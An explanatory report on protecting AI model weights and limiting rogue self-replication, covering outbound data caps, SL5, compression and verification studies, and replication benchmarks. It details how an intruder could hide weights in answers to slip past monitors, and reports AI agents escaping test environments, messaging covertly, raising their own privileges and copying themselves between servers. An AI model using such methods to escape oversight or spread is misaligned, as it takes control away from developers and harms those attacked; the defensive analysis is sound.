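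The protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks. According to the August commentary, Anthropic believes that no leading developer can currently stop such states. The company also worries that thieves will have more reason to try to steal the weights as developers close off easier ways to copy or misuse a model.

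Anthropic's view of full isolation changed during 2026. In May, it wrote in its published safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its main workflows would lose if air-gapped, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon.

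### The SL5 standard

The most demanding version of the cap so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is meant to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people who are years ahead of publicly known techniques and have up to $1 billion to spend.

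Their standard puts the weights, and every machine that works directly on them, in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit should be low enough to prevent a theft within any period that matters, even if nobody detects the attempt. The standard treats monitoring as an additional layer, whereas Anthropic's cap relies on it.

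Thiergart and colleagues state that a cap on outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. As the 3 TB example shows, a model that serves the public may well not meet this condition.

Their design avoids the problem by not serving the public. The enclave sits inside a wider network that is itself air-gapped, and the main intended user is a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research. Such a company might need only results and plans to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and having the protected model write plans for experiments that less capable models carry out elsewhere. If the company also wanted to sell access to the same model, it would need copies of the weights on servers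 that customers could reach, and the enclave would not protect those copies.

The cap would hinder companies that train one model across several sites. During training, each site calculates changes to the weights, and the sites must regularly combine them. Without compression, one set of changes can be about as large as the weights themselves. For the 2 TB model, each exchange would take 20 days at 100 GB a day, but ordinary training needs exchanges far more often. Loosening the cap enough to send a full set of changes in an hour would also allow the weights to be sent out in about an hour.

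The standard does not allow direct network connections between enclaves, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make training across sites infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, in which the sites exchange their changes once a day by physical delivery, and list the matter as an open question. Developers have been moving towards training across several sites, so they may resist this part of the standard most.

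The buildings and chips would take years to prepare, and the SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of this level of security by 2028 or 2029. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### Physical theft and insiders

A person who copies the weights onto a pocket-sized 2 TB storage device can carry them out in minutes, whatever the cap. Redwood Research still considers it a big win to force thieves to steal the weights physically. A hacker can attack a network from another country with little personal risk, whereas a physical thief has to get somebody into the building and out again.

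The post suggests that guards search and scan everyone who leaves, and that maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Metal detectors could still miss a storage device made without metal. The post also considers thieves who drill through a wall, or who hide a small robot in the building during construction to drill its way out later. The hidden robot would be a problem for the post's schedule, which allows people to move freely in and out until training starts.

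Thiergart and colleagues base their physical rules on US government standards for rooms that hold classified information. The protected areas have interlocking doors, alarms and no wireless devices. Shielding and special power supplies keep the equipment from leaking information through radio emissions or fluctuations in its electricity use. The chips also need protection, because the weights are unencrypted inside them during computation, and a spy in the factory could add a backdoor that bypasses the other protections. The Foundation for American Innovation says current data centre standards rarely require enough shielding outside classified settings.

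Insiders are harder to guard against because some employees need access to do their jobs. Anthropic says that an employee who wants access to its model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission soon expires. This stops a lone thief or a stolen account, but not two people working together. The SL5 standard also requires two authorised people to be present in protected areas at all times, with deeper background checks for more sensitive jobs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against a foreign intelligence service without the government's help.

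The staff may not even work for the developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models in those companies' data centres, where their employees control the doors and the machines, so the weights can be no more secure than the host. Anthropic is now building its own data centres. In October 2026 it added their physical security to its goals for the following July, after acknowledging that its air-gapped prototypes had not focused on matching physical controls.

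## Measuring how much the outbound cap buys

Redwood Research's case for caps rested on the hope that a model's answers could be compressed to 0.1 bit per token, while thieves would have to take the weights at close to full size. In tests since then, researchers have so far compressed answers less than Redwood hoped and weights more than normal practice would suggest. Both results weaken the cap. Checking the answers for hidden data restores some of the lost protection.

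### Shrinking the answers

Rinberg and colleagues tested several ways for a protected data centre to compress what it sends out. Their lossless method, which reproduces the text exactly, uses arithmetic coding. As in Redwood's design, the sender and receiver share a small language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the small model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. The correct token's slice has width 0.5. The sender divides that slice in the same way for the second token, which leaves a width of 0.45, and again for the third, which leaves 0.045. Any number inside the last slice identifies all three tokens, because the receiver can repeat the divisions. Picking out a slice that narrow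 takes about log₂(1 ÷ 0.045) ≈ 4.5 bits, compared with about 45 bits for three uncompressed tokens. In general, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the sender needs fewer bits when the small model predicts the answer better.

A model with 7 billion weights compressed text from a large collection of real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of its original size. Rinberg and colleagues trained small add-ons for the model, each specialised in one topic, such as programming or business. With the right add-on, the ratio fell to 0.09. A selector given only the user's question chose the right add-on just 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10, because even the wrong add-on helped. Results were similar on a second collection of conversations, where ordinary compression programs reached only 0.36 to 0.49.

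A compression ratio of 0.09 works out to about 1.4 bits per token, 14 times the rate Redwood hoped for. At that rate, the 3 TB model that writes 1.1 trillion tokens a day needs a cap of about 190 GB a day, and stealing the model takes 16 days. The theft would take seven months at the rate Redwood hoped for, and a day and a half without compression.

The developer can compress text further if customers don't need the exact wording. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. This cut the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, or to 0.034 when Opus wrote ten versions and sent the most compressible. The rewritten text was about a quarter as long but still took about half as many bits, because rewriting mostly removed filler that the small model could predict. If all traffic compressed to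 0.034, stealing the 3 TB model would take about six weeks. The tests covered only mathematics and programming, and they measured whether the answers were right, not whether they were clear or useful to a reader.

Arithmetic coding also poses an engineering problem, because it works only if the sender and receiver calculate exactly the same probabilities, and AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. A tiny mismatch can make the rest of the message unreadable. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the encoding at intervals, but they consider reliable compression between different machines an open problem.

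### Ten yes/no answers

Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model outside the protected data centre, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its attempt. Opus, the large model inside, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the data centre, at one bit each. If a copy of Haiku inside the data centre can produce the same questions, they don't need to be sent. Otherwise, the outside Haiku's questions can be sent in, since the cap limits only outbound data.

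A full Opus solution to an AIME problem takes about 18,000 bits, so ten bits is about 0.0006 of its size. Across all the tests, this ratio ranged from 0.0006 to 0.004. But the method often fails. The table shows the share of problems that Haiku corrected, counting only those that it originally got wrong and a larger Claude model got right. The last column shows the results when Haiku answered its own questions.

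| Test | Problems | Corrected with Opus's answers | Corrected with Haiku's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
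| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

Rinberg and colleagues summarise this as recovering 23–72% of the capability gap on the first five tests, which are easier, and 7–38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. More importantly, Haiku did nearly as well in most tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from making it check its work. Opus had also seen the correct solution before answering, which wouldn't be possible in a real system. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped only slightly and inconsistently.

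A developer could try the ten questions first and send a compressed answer whenever the questions failed. Those compressed answers would make up nearly all the outbound data. If the questions worked for half of all answers, and those answers were of typical length, outbound data would fall by only about half. For now, 1.4 bits per token is the best measured figure for a general chatbot that has to deliver its answers intact.

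### Shrinking the weights

Companies already compress weights to make models cheaper to run, often by a factor of two or four. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to work well and quickly. A thief can compress them further, since a damaged copy is still useful if further training can repair it. Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps, using two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

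| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues call the 1.15-bit result 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The repair used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the model's ability survived in the compressed file.

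The exam score makes the repaired model look slightly better than it was, because the model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. At 1.15 bits, it gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower, on average, than the original model did.

The larger model lost far more, dropping 22 points at 11-fold compression, but Brown and colleagues repaired it with only a twentieth as much text, so the drop doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. They suspect larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, to 0.1 bit per weight, the restored weights stayed close to the originals. On this basis, they suggest that 100-fold compression or more might be possible. But they didn't have the resources to test whether the restored model still worked, and a model can perform badly even when its weights are close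 to the originals. The achievable compression for models the size of today's best is unknown.

The saving also depends on how the developer stores the weights. If the file on the server already uses 4 bits per weight, a thief who compresses it to 1.15 bits per weight shrinks it only about 3.5-fold.

Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less regular weights, which are harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3–10%. They also tested a relative of Redwood's shuffling defence. A thief could largely undo it for a single layer with little effort, although reassembling a whole model proved much harder. A third defence helps investigators trace a stolen copy but does not slow the theft. The developer hides a 128-bit label in the weights recording where and when that copy was in use. The label survived further training, but nobody had tried to remove it deliberately.

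### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues combine these quantities in a formula for an intruder who controls the model's servers but wants to stay unnoticed. The intruder hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers and collects them through customer accounts. The theft takes, in days,

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

- **M** is the size of the weights in bits. Brown and colleagues use 28.8 trillion bits, or 3.6 TB, for a model with 1.8 trillion weights.
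- **c** is the fraction of that size left after compression. They use 1/32.
- **E** is the number of bits each user receives per day. Ten pages of text come to 240,000 bits.
- **N** is the number of accounts the intruder controls. They use 200,000, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million users.
- **s** is the share of each answer's bits that can carry hidden data. They use 0.1.

With these values, the intruder gets 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. Stealing the uncompressed weights would take 28.8 trillion ÷ 4.8 billion = 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Compressing them to 1/32 of their size would cut that to about 188 days.

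If the defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the theft's chance of success is (1 − p)^T. The last two columns of the table give this chance for the compressed weights.

| What each user receives per day | Full-size weights | Weights at 1/32 | Success if p = 0.1% | Success if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 83% | 15% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 99.6% | 96% |
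| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | over 99% | over 99% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | over 99% | over 99% |

When the service sends text, an intruder's chance of success depends heavily on p, the probability that defenders notice the theft on a given day. An intruder taking full-size weights would have only about a 0.2% chance even if p were 0.1%. If the weights are compressed, defenders need a p of about 1.2% to hold the intruder's chance to 10%. If the service sends images, they need a p of about 47% for the same result.

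Images matter so much because one 1.5-megabyte picture contains as many bits as 50 days of this user's text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The language model would send out only text, such as a description of a picture, and a system outside the cap would produce the picture from it. This works only if the model worth protecting doesn't generate the pictures or speech itself.

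The formula probably makes theft look easier than it is in some respects. A compression factor of 1/32 means 0.5 bits per weight, slightly below the lowest level tested, at which the small model had already lost 8 points. At the better-supported 14-fold compression, the text-only theft takes about 430 days. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that they keep p the same however fast the thief works, and ignore the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers. An intruder who did more each day would presumably be easier to notice. However, p = 0.1% is not absurdly low for a careful intruder, and at that rate a theft has an even chance of going unnoticed for almost two years.

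### Recomputing the answers

The developer can try to reduce the factor s by recomputing a model's answers on a trusted computer and comparing them with what the servers actually sent. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so the same model, question and seed should give the same answer. If a server changed the answer to carry hidden data, its tokens wouldn't match the recomputed ones.

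Honest answers don't always match either, because of the same rounding differences that cause trouble for arithmetic coding. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that when a fixed model's work on a fixed input was repeated 20 times, 16 of the repeats matched the first run token for token. A checker has to tolerate such differences, so an intruder can hide data within the tolerance.

A 2025 verification scheme limits how much data can be hidden in the choice of tokens in an answer. If the checker would accept any of A different tokens at some point in the answer, that token can carry at most log₂ A bits of hidden data. At about 98% of positions in experiments with the scheme, only one token was acceptable, so it could carry no hidden data (log₂ 1 = 0 bits). Averaging log₂ A over all positions gives a ceiling on hidden bits per token that applies to every method of hiding data in the choice of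 tokens, including methods nobody has thought of.

They tested four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights on 500 questions from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the ceiling was below 0.5% of what unchecked tokens could carry, which they describe as a slowdown of more than 200 times. An unchecked token from this model's vocabulary could carry about 17 bits, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calculates that about 0.1 bit per token remains.

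The false-positive rate, which is the share of honest tokens that the checker labels "dangerous", was below 0.01%. That rate is per token, not per answer or customer. The checker could also give up to 0.5% of tokens a milder label, "suspicious", without those counting as false positives. A service that writes 1.1 trillion tokens a day would produce up to 110 million false "dangerous" labels a day, so the developer needs some way to combine them before anyone responds, which the scheme does not specify.

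False labels explain much of the poor result when Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treated a single "dangerous" token as an alarm. Their test streams for the same model had 250 answers and about 70,000 tokens. Even if only 0.01% of tokens were falsely labeled, each harmless stream should contain about seven false labels.

They replaced the alarm with a running score that starts at 1, rises after each answer with unusual mismatches and falls after each answer without them. On honest traffic the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Including a similar allowance for errors in setting up the monitor, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee assumes that the questions, hardware and software stay like those used to set up the monitor, so a company that keeps changing its service would have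 to keep recalibrating it.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught intruders who didn't know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. Intruders who knew the seed could do better. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught them within 250 answers when they leaked 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B, it never caught them, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest answers contained more mismatches, which made the intruders' mismatches harder to detect. As Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out, such rates may make stealing a whole model very slow, but they don't protect small secrets like passwords.

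The checks take fairly little computation. A computer can process a finished answer in one pass, which uses the chips several times more efficiently than writing it token by token. Only a random sample of answers needs checking. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of them. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a closely related method works with unmodified standard software on batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, though at that size the result applies only to the batch as a whole.

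The ceiling holds only if several other things are true:

- The checking computer runs the right code and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- Every answer that leaves has a matching question and a record that intruders can't alter.
- Intruders can't predict which answers the developer will check.
- They can't choose or influence the seed.
- They have no other way to send data, such as the timing of messages.

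An intruder who has taken over the main servers may well be able to reach the checking computer too, but that computer is easier to isolate because it only needs to send out its verdicts. A cryptographic proof that the server ran the right model would reduce the need for trust, but producing one can be very slow. In the *Seal, Then Sample* system, running a 70-billion-weight model once and proving the run took about 13.9 hours, even though the proof covered only a sample of the computation.

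### Putting the measurements together

This example reuses Brown and colleagues' 3.6 TB model and 100 million users, and assumes the service sends only text. The users receive 500 billion words a day, which is about 3 TB uncompressed, or 670 billion tokens. The example also assumes that thieves can shrink the weights 14-fold, to about 260 GB. One thief takes over the whole outbound link and sends data at full capacity. Another hides data in answers to 0.2% of the accounts.

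| Defences | Thief who seizes the link | Thief who uses 0.2% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cap just above the uncompressed text (3 TB a day) | 2 hours | 14 months |
| Cap just above text at 1.4 bits per token (117 GB a day) | 2 days | 14 months |
| The lower cap, with every answer checked before it leaves | 1 month | 42 years |

Compressing the text and checking the answers together raise the first thief's time from 2 hours to one month. Compression lowers the cap about 26-fold and checking slows theft 200-fold, so multiplying the two would give more than 14 months, but the two defences remove much of the same capacity. The 200-fold slowdown is based on an unchecked token carrying up to 17 bits, and the lower cap has already cut that to 1.4. Checking then cuts it to 0.1, which is only another 14-fold. Once the checks work, the lower cap adds nothing to the time, although it still matters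 if the checks fail.

Compressing the text does nothing against the second thief, who needs only 600 megabytes a day, well under either cap. Checking helps by a factor of about 36 rather than 200, because data hidden in readable text was already limited to about 3.6 bits per token.

The one-month figure in the table also depends on the developer checking every answer before release. If the developer only checks a sample afterwards, the first thief can ignore the checks and take the weights in two days, unless someone cuts the link in time. The 42-year figure is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on a compression result from a model with 1.5 billion weights and a checking result from one with 30 billion, both applied to a model with 1.8 trillion.

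A large volume of output can undo the cap's protection even when every measurement is accurate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity, with an intruder controlling every answer. If each token leaked only 0.1 bit, about 40 megabits per second could still get out, enough to take a 1 TB model in less than three days. Images are worse. If the 100 million users each received one picture a day from inside the boundary, the cap would have to allow about 150 TB a day, and an intruder who took over the link could send out the compressed weights in under three minutes.

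## Autonomous replication, and what compute and network limits cut off

An outbound cap is meant to keep a model's weights in one place. If they get out anyway, or if the developer has published them, a copy still needs a computer with enough memory to hold it, and that computer must be paid for or used without its owner noticing. Defenders can therefore also limit the network links an AI can use, the servers it can rent and the payments it can make.

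### The pathway METR describes

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out the pathway in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A model's weights leave the developer's control, through theft, open release or the model's own actions.
2. Copies obtain computers and money.
3. They use these to run more copies, so the population grows.
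4. The population resists attempts to shut it down.
5. Harm follows, for example from large-scale cyberattacks.

METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AI agents. The agents could earn money from fraud, such as email scams. They could get chips through front companies, or buy gaming hardware that nobody tracks. To survive, they could spread over many small hidden sites, so that investigators who found one would not find the rest. People already do all of these things, so the agents would not need superhuman abilities.

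METR still gave the threat lower priority than others, such as AI that speeds up AI research. A reasonable case for that ranking is that copies that merely survive do limited harm, and would need some further dangerous skill to cause a catastrophe. They would also face companies and governments with far more chips and with models at least as good.

AI companies have also given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic's policy first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Over the same period, the measured ability of AI systems to replicate rose steeply.

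### What the tests have measured

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests these abilities with 65 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining model weights, getting money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running outside human control. In one task, an agent has to open a cloud computing account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to copy itself across a network and have the copy do the same.

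The best of seven models passed 15 of the 20 families, or nine if only the hardest versions count. A pass meant a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds 7% of the time meets that standard, since 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52. The standard overstates the ability of an agent that gets only one chance, but it is reasonable for one that can keep trying.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models from mid-2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were good at getting money and computing power but still struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate without prompting.

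RepliBench scores each ability separately, but an agent replicating itself has to complete every step in sequence. An agent with a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

Newer tests run more of the sequence at once. In the copying experiment by Air and colleagues, the agent also had to break into the second server and find login details. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, up from 0% for GPT-5. None of these models had access to its own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

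These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. But refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can train them away, and Air and colleagues could often avoid them just by describing the task as a hacking competition.

Breaking into the second server was often easier than getting a copy of the model to work there. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but got a copy working in only six. Installing a model on an unfamiliar machine involves a lot of fiddly work with drivers, software versions and memory limits.

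Two Anthropic researchers have since tested that step on cheap hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with 9 billion weights got another model running on eight of nine types of machine. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study, passing troubleshooting notes from one generation to the next raised the success rate from 45% to as much as 84%. Copies could therefore get better at spreading even if the model itself never changed.

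Zhou and Freeman also ran the whole sequence on a simplified network. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, tried to plant an 8-billion-weight model on eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five runs, and seven in the other. However, GLM-5.2 did the planting, and the model it planted was much weaker. Models with up to 30 billion weights can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they improved at the historical rate.

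### Copying for an afternoon and surviving for weeks

In the most striking demonstration so far, Air and colleagues gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy spread to Finland, and the next copy spread to India. Each copy found and exploited a different weakness, with no human help. Air and colleagues stopped the experiment after 2 hours and 41 minutes, although the last copy was ready to continue.

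The researchers made this much easier than it would be in practice. They supplied each target's address, planted one simple weakness in it and installed no defences. They also left login details where an intruder could find them, which is rare in real web applications. Every target had a suitable AI chip, but few machines on the internet do. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding such machines that are both reachable and vulnerable.

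Offensive cybersecurity specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expects even a medium level of monitoring to make a big difference, because an intruder who sends 100 GB through a company's network for each new machine is very easy to notice. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also doubts that anything as large as Anthropic's most powerful models could currently spread this way.

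The objection that weight transfers are conspicuous is strong for well-run company networks but weaker elsewhere. Some agents in Air and colleagues' experiment chose on their own to download the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Many legitimate users download weights from the site every day. A server that the agent has rented may also have no security team to notice the transfer.

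No published test has shown a population of AI copies surviving for weeks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compared RepliBench with another 2025 study with more alarming results. It concluded that both were weak evidence, pointing in opposite directions, and that neither showed sustained replication against realistic obstacles. The 2026 experiments make copying look much more feasible, but they were short and ran on machines the researchers controlled. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch reporting, still lists lasting access to servers, and the means to pay for them, as major obstacles.

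A self-replicating AI can spread even if its attacks are unreliable, because it can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment with a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The worm carried a language model small enough to run on one chip. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept returning to difficult machines until one got in. Retrying helps the worm spread, but it also gives defenders more failed break-ins to notice. It would be irresponsible to test long-term survival by releasing a replicator on the open internet, so the evidence about it will probably stay indirect until there is an incident.

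### How much hardware a copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of its AI chips. The number of servers that one copy needs is at least

(P × b ÷ 8) ÷ M, rounded up

where P is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight, and M is the memory of one server in bytes.

A model with 3 trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, occupies 3 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 trillion bytes, or 1.5 TB. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB. Since 1,500 ÷ 640 ≈ 2.3, each copy needs at least three servers. Three servers have 1,920 GB, which leaves 420 GB for the model's working memory during conversations.

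Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5–8 an hour. At that price, the 24 chips would cost $60–96 an hour, or roughly $530,000–840,000 a year. A thousand copies would take 24,000 chips and more than half a billion dollars a year. But one copy can handle many conversations at once, so a rogue operation might get a lot of work done with only a few copies.

The table compares this with the smaller models in Air and colleagues' experiment.

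| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware for one copy | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion weights, 4 bits each | 1,500 GB | Three servers of eight H100s | $60–96 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | Two H100s | $5–8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16 bits each | 54 GB | One A100, an older chip | $1–2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | A good gaming card | – |

Newer chips also reduce the number of servers needed. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold the 3-trillion-weight model. Eight of the later B300 chips have more than 2 TB in total, so one server is enough. A rule based on customers renting several servers at once would therefore miss this model on the newest hardware.

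The servers do not need an especially fast connection either. If each one holds different layers of the model, it only has to pass on an intermediate result for each token. For a very large model this might be about 32 kilobytes, so a 1 GB/s link could handle around 30,000 tokens a second. Ordinary data centre networking may well be enough, which makes it hard to stop large models by restricting specialised network equipment.

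Zhou and Freeman split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. According to 华尔街见闻, each box cost $55 and had 4 GB of memory. The model generated 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-word page would take about half an hour.

Criminals already control many such devices through botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. One botnet, Kimwolf, infected more than 2 million devices at its peak. If each copy ran on 15 devices, that many could run about 133,000 copies. Yet 华尔街见闻 reports that their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s, and a single copy of the 3-trillion-weight model needs 24. The copies hardest to find could therefore also do little, at least until they broke into better hardware. Zhou and Freeman warn that later systems might target data centre chips, but their experiments did not demonstrate this (The Korea Times, *AI models may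 soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026).

### Permitted addresses and computing quotas

The earliest limit after the outbound cap is an allowlist, a list of the network addresses an AI agent may contact. The company that runs the agent enforces it, usually with a firewall that blocks all other addresses. If the list is short and the firewall is sound, the allowlist can be a hard limit on where the agent sends a copy of itself or which machines it attacks.

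Agents are useful partly because they can reach many websites and services, so companies tend to add to the list of allowed sites. An agent can use any listed site that lets visitors post or store data to pass messages to others. If the list includes a site that hosts open-weight models, an agent can download a model without sending any weights out.

OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in 2026, which shows how such a boundary can fail. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used a secret message board and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Other OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages on an obscure German wiki since May. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached outside networks during internal tests.

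These agents did not need to replicate because OpenAI was already running them, which also made them easier to stop. Albeu reports that engineers have so far contained such incidents by switching the models off. That would not be enough if copies were also running on other people's machines.

A compute quota caps how many chips an account or an agent can use. Developers set quotas for their own agents, and cloud companies set them for customers. A quota is a hard limit if the agent can't change it or open another account, but neither condition is safe to assume. CBS News reports that in a separate incident, OpenAI's agents raised their own privileges in software that OpenAI hosted and attacked the company's internal networks. An agent outside the company could get around an eight-chip quota by opening three accounts with eight chips each.

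The effect of a quota also depends on the model's size. A quota of eight H100s is too small for the 3-trillion-weight model but enough for four copies of Qwen3.5-122B or eight of Qwen3.6-27B. A cloud company can't lower the quota much further without turning away ordinary customers.

Both limits apply only where somebody enforces them, so the original developer's allowlist and quotas have no effect on a copy running on a stolen or privately owned machine. Limits enforced by the chips themselves could still apply there, but only on machines with chips that support this.

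### Identity checks and payments

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a practice known as "know your customer" (KYC). Cloud companies can do the same before renting out AI chips. Some ask only for an email address and a payment method, while a stricter check compares an identity document with a photograph of the customer.

In 2025, stricter identity checks stopped the AI agents tested in RepliBench. One task required agents to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie, and every model failed. Some tried to draw the card with simple graphics software. AISI expected that better image generators would soon let agents pass, so the result is poor evidence about agents in late 2026. Albeu's later report still describes identity checks as an obstacle, but only for some rentals.

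Even a perfect identity check doesn't show what the customer will run. An agent could pay a person to open the account, work through a company with a real director and address, or find a provider that doesn't check. At least one customer has reported renting three eight-H100 servers without any identity check, which is exactly enough for one copy of the 3-trillion-weight model. Identity checks therefore hinder an agent but don't reliably stop it. They also leave a record that can help investigators later.

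Researchers disagree about whether governments could close these gaps. Optimists accept that it is hard to stop AI agents from making money through crime, but think it is fairly easy to stop them from spending it on servers, because large AI servers come from identifiable suppliers and an operation becomes more visible as it grows. If the world could agree to slow AI development in general, it could presumably also agree to restrict rogue agents.

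The pessimists reply that many chips are already in private hands, with no record of where they are. Agents could hire people to buy gaming cards in shops, or set up a fake start-up to order more powerful chips. They could put the machines in a data centre that does few checks on its customers, or in an ordinary office, since running a model takes much less power than training one. If the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might keep theirs weak to attract business.

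The pessimists claim that nobody could remove rogue agents completely, but they do not generally claim that the agents could win a large share of the world's chips. The optimists could therefore still be right that controls would keep the agents few. The hardware figures suggest that both sides are right, but about different models. Identity checks could realistically target someone who spends half a million dollars a year on 24 data centre chips, but not someone whose model needs only one gaming card.

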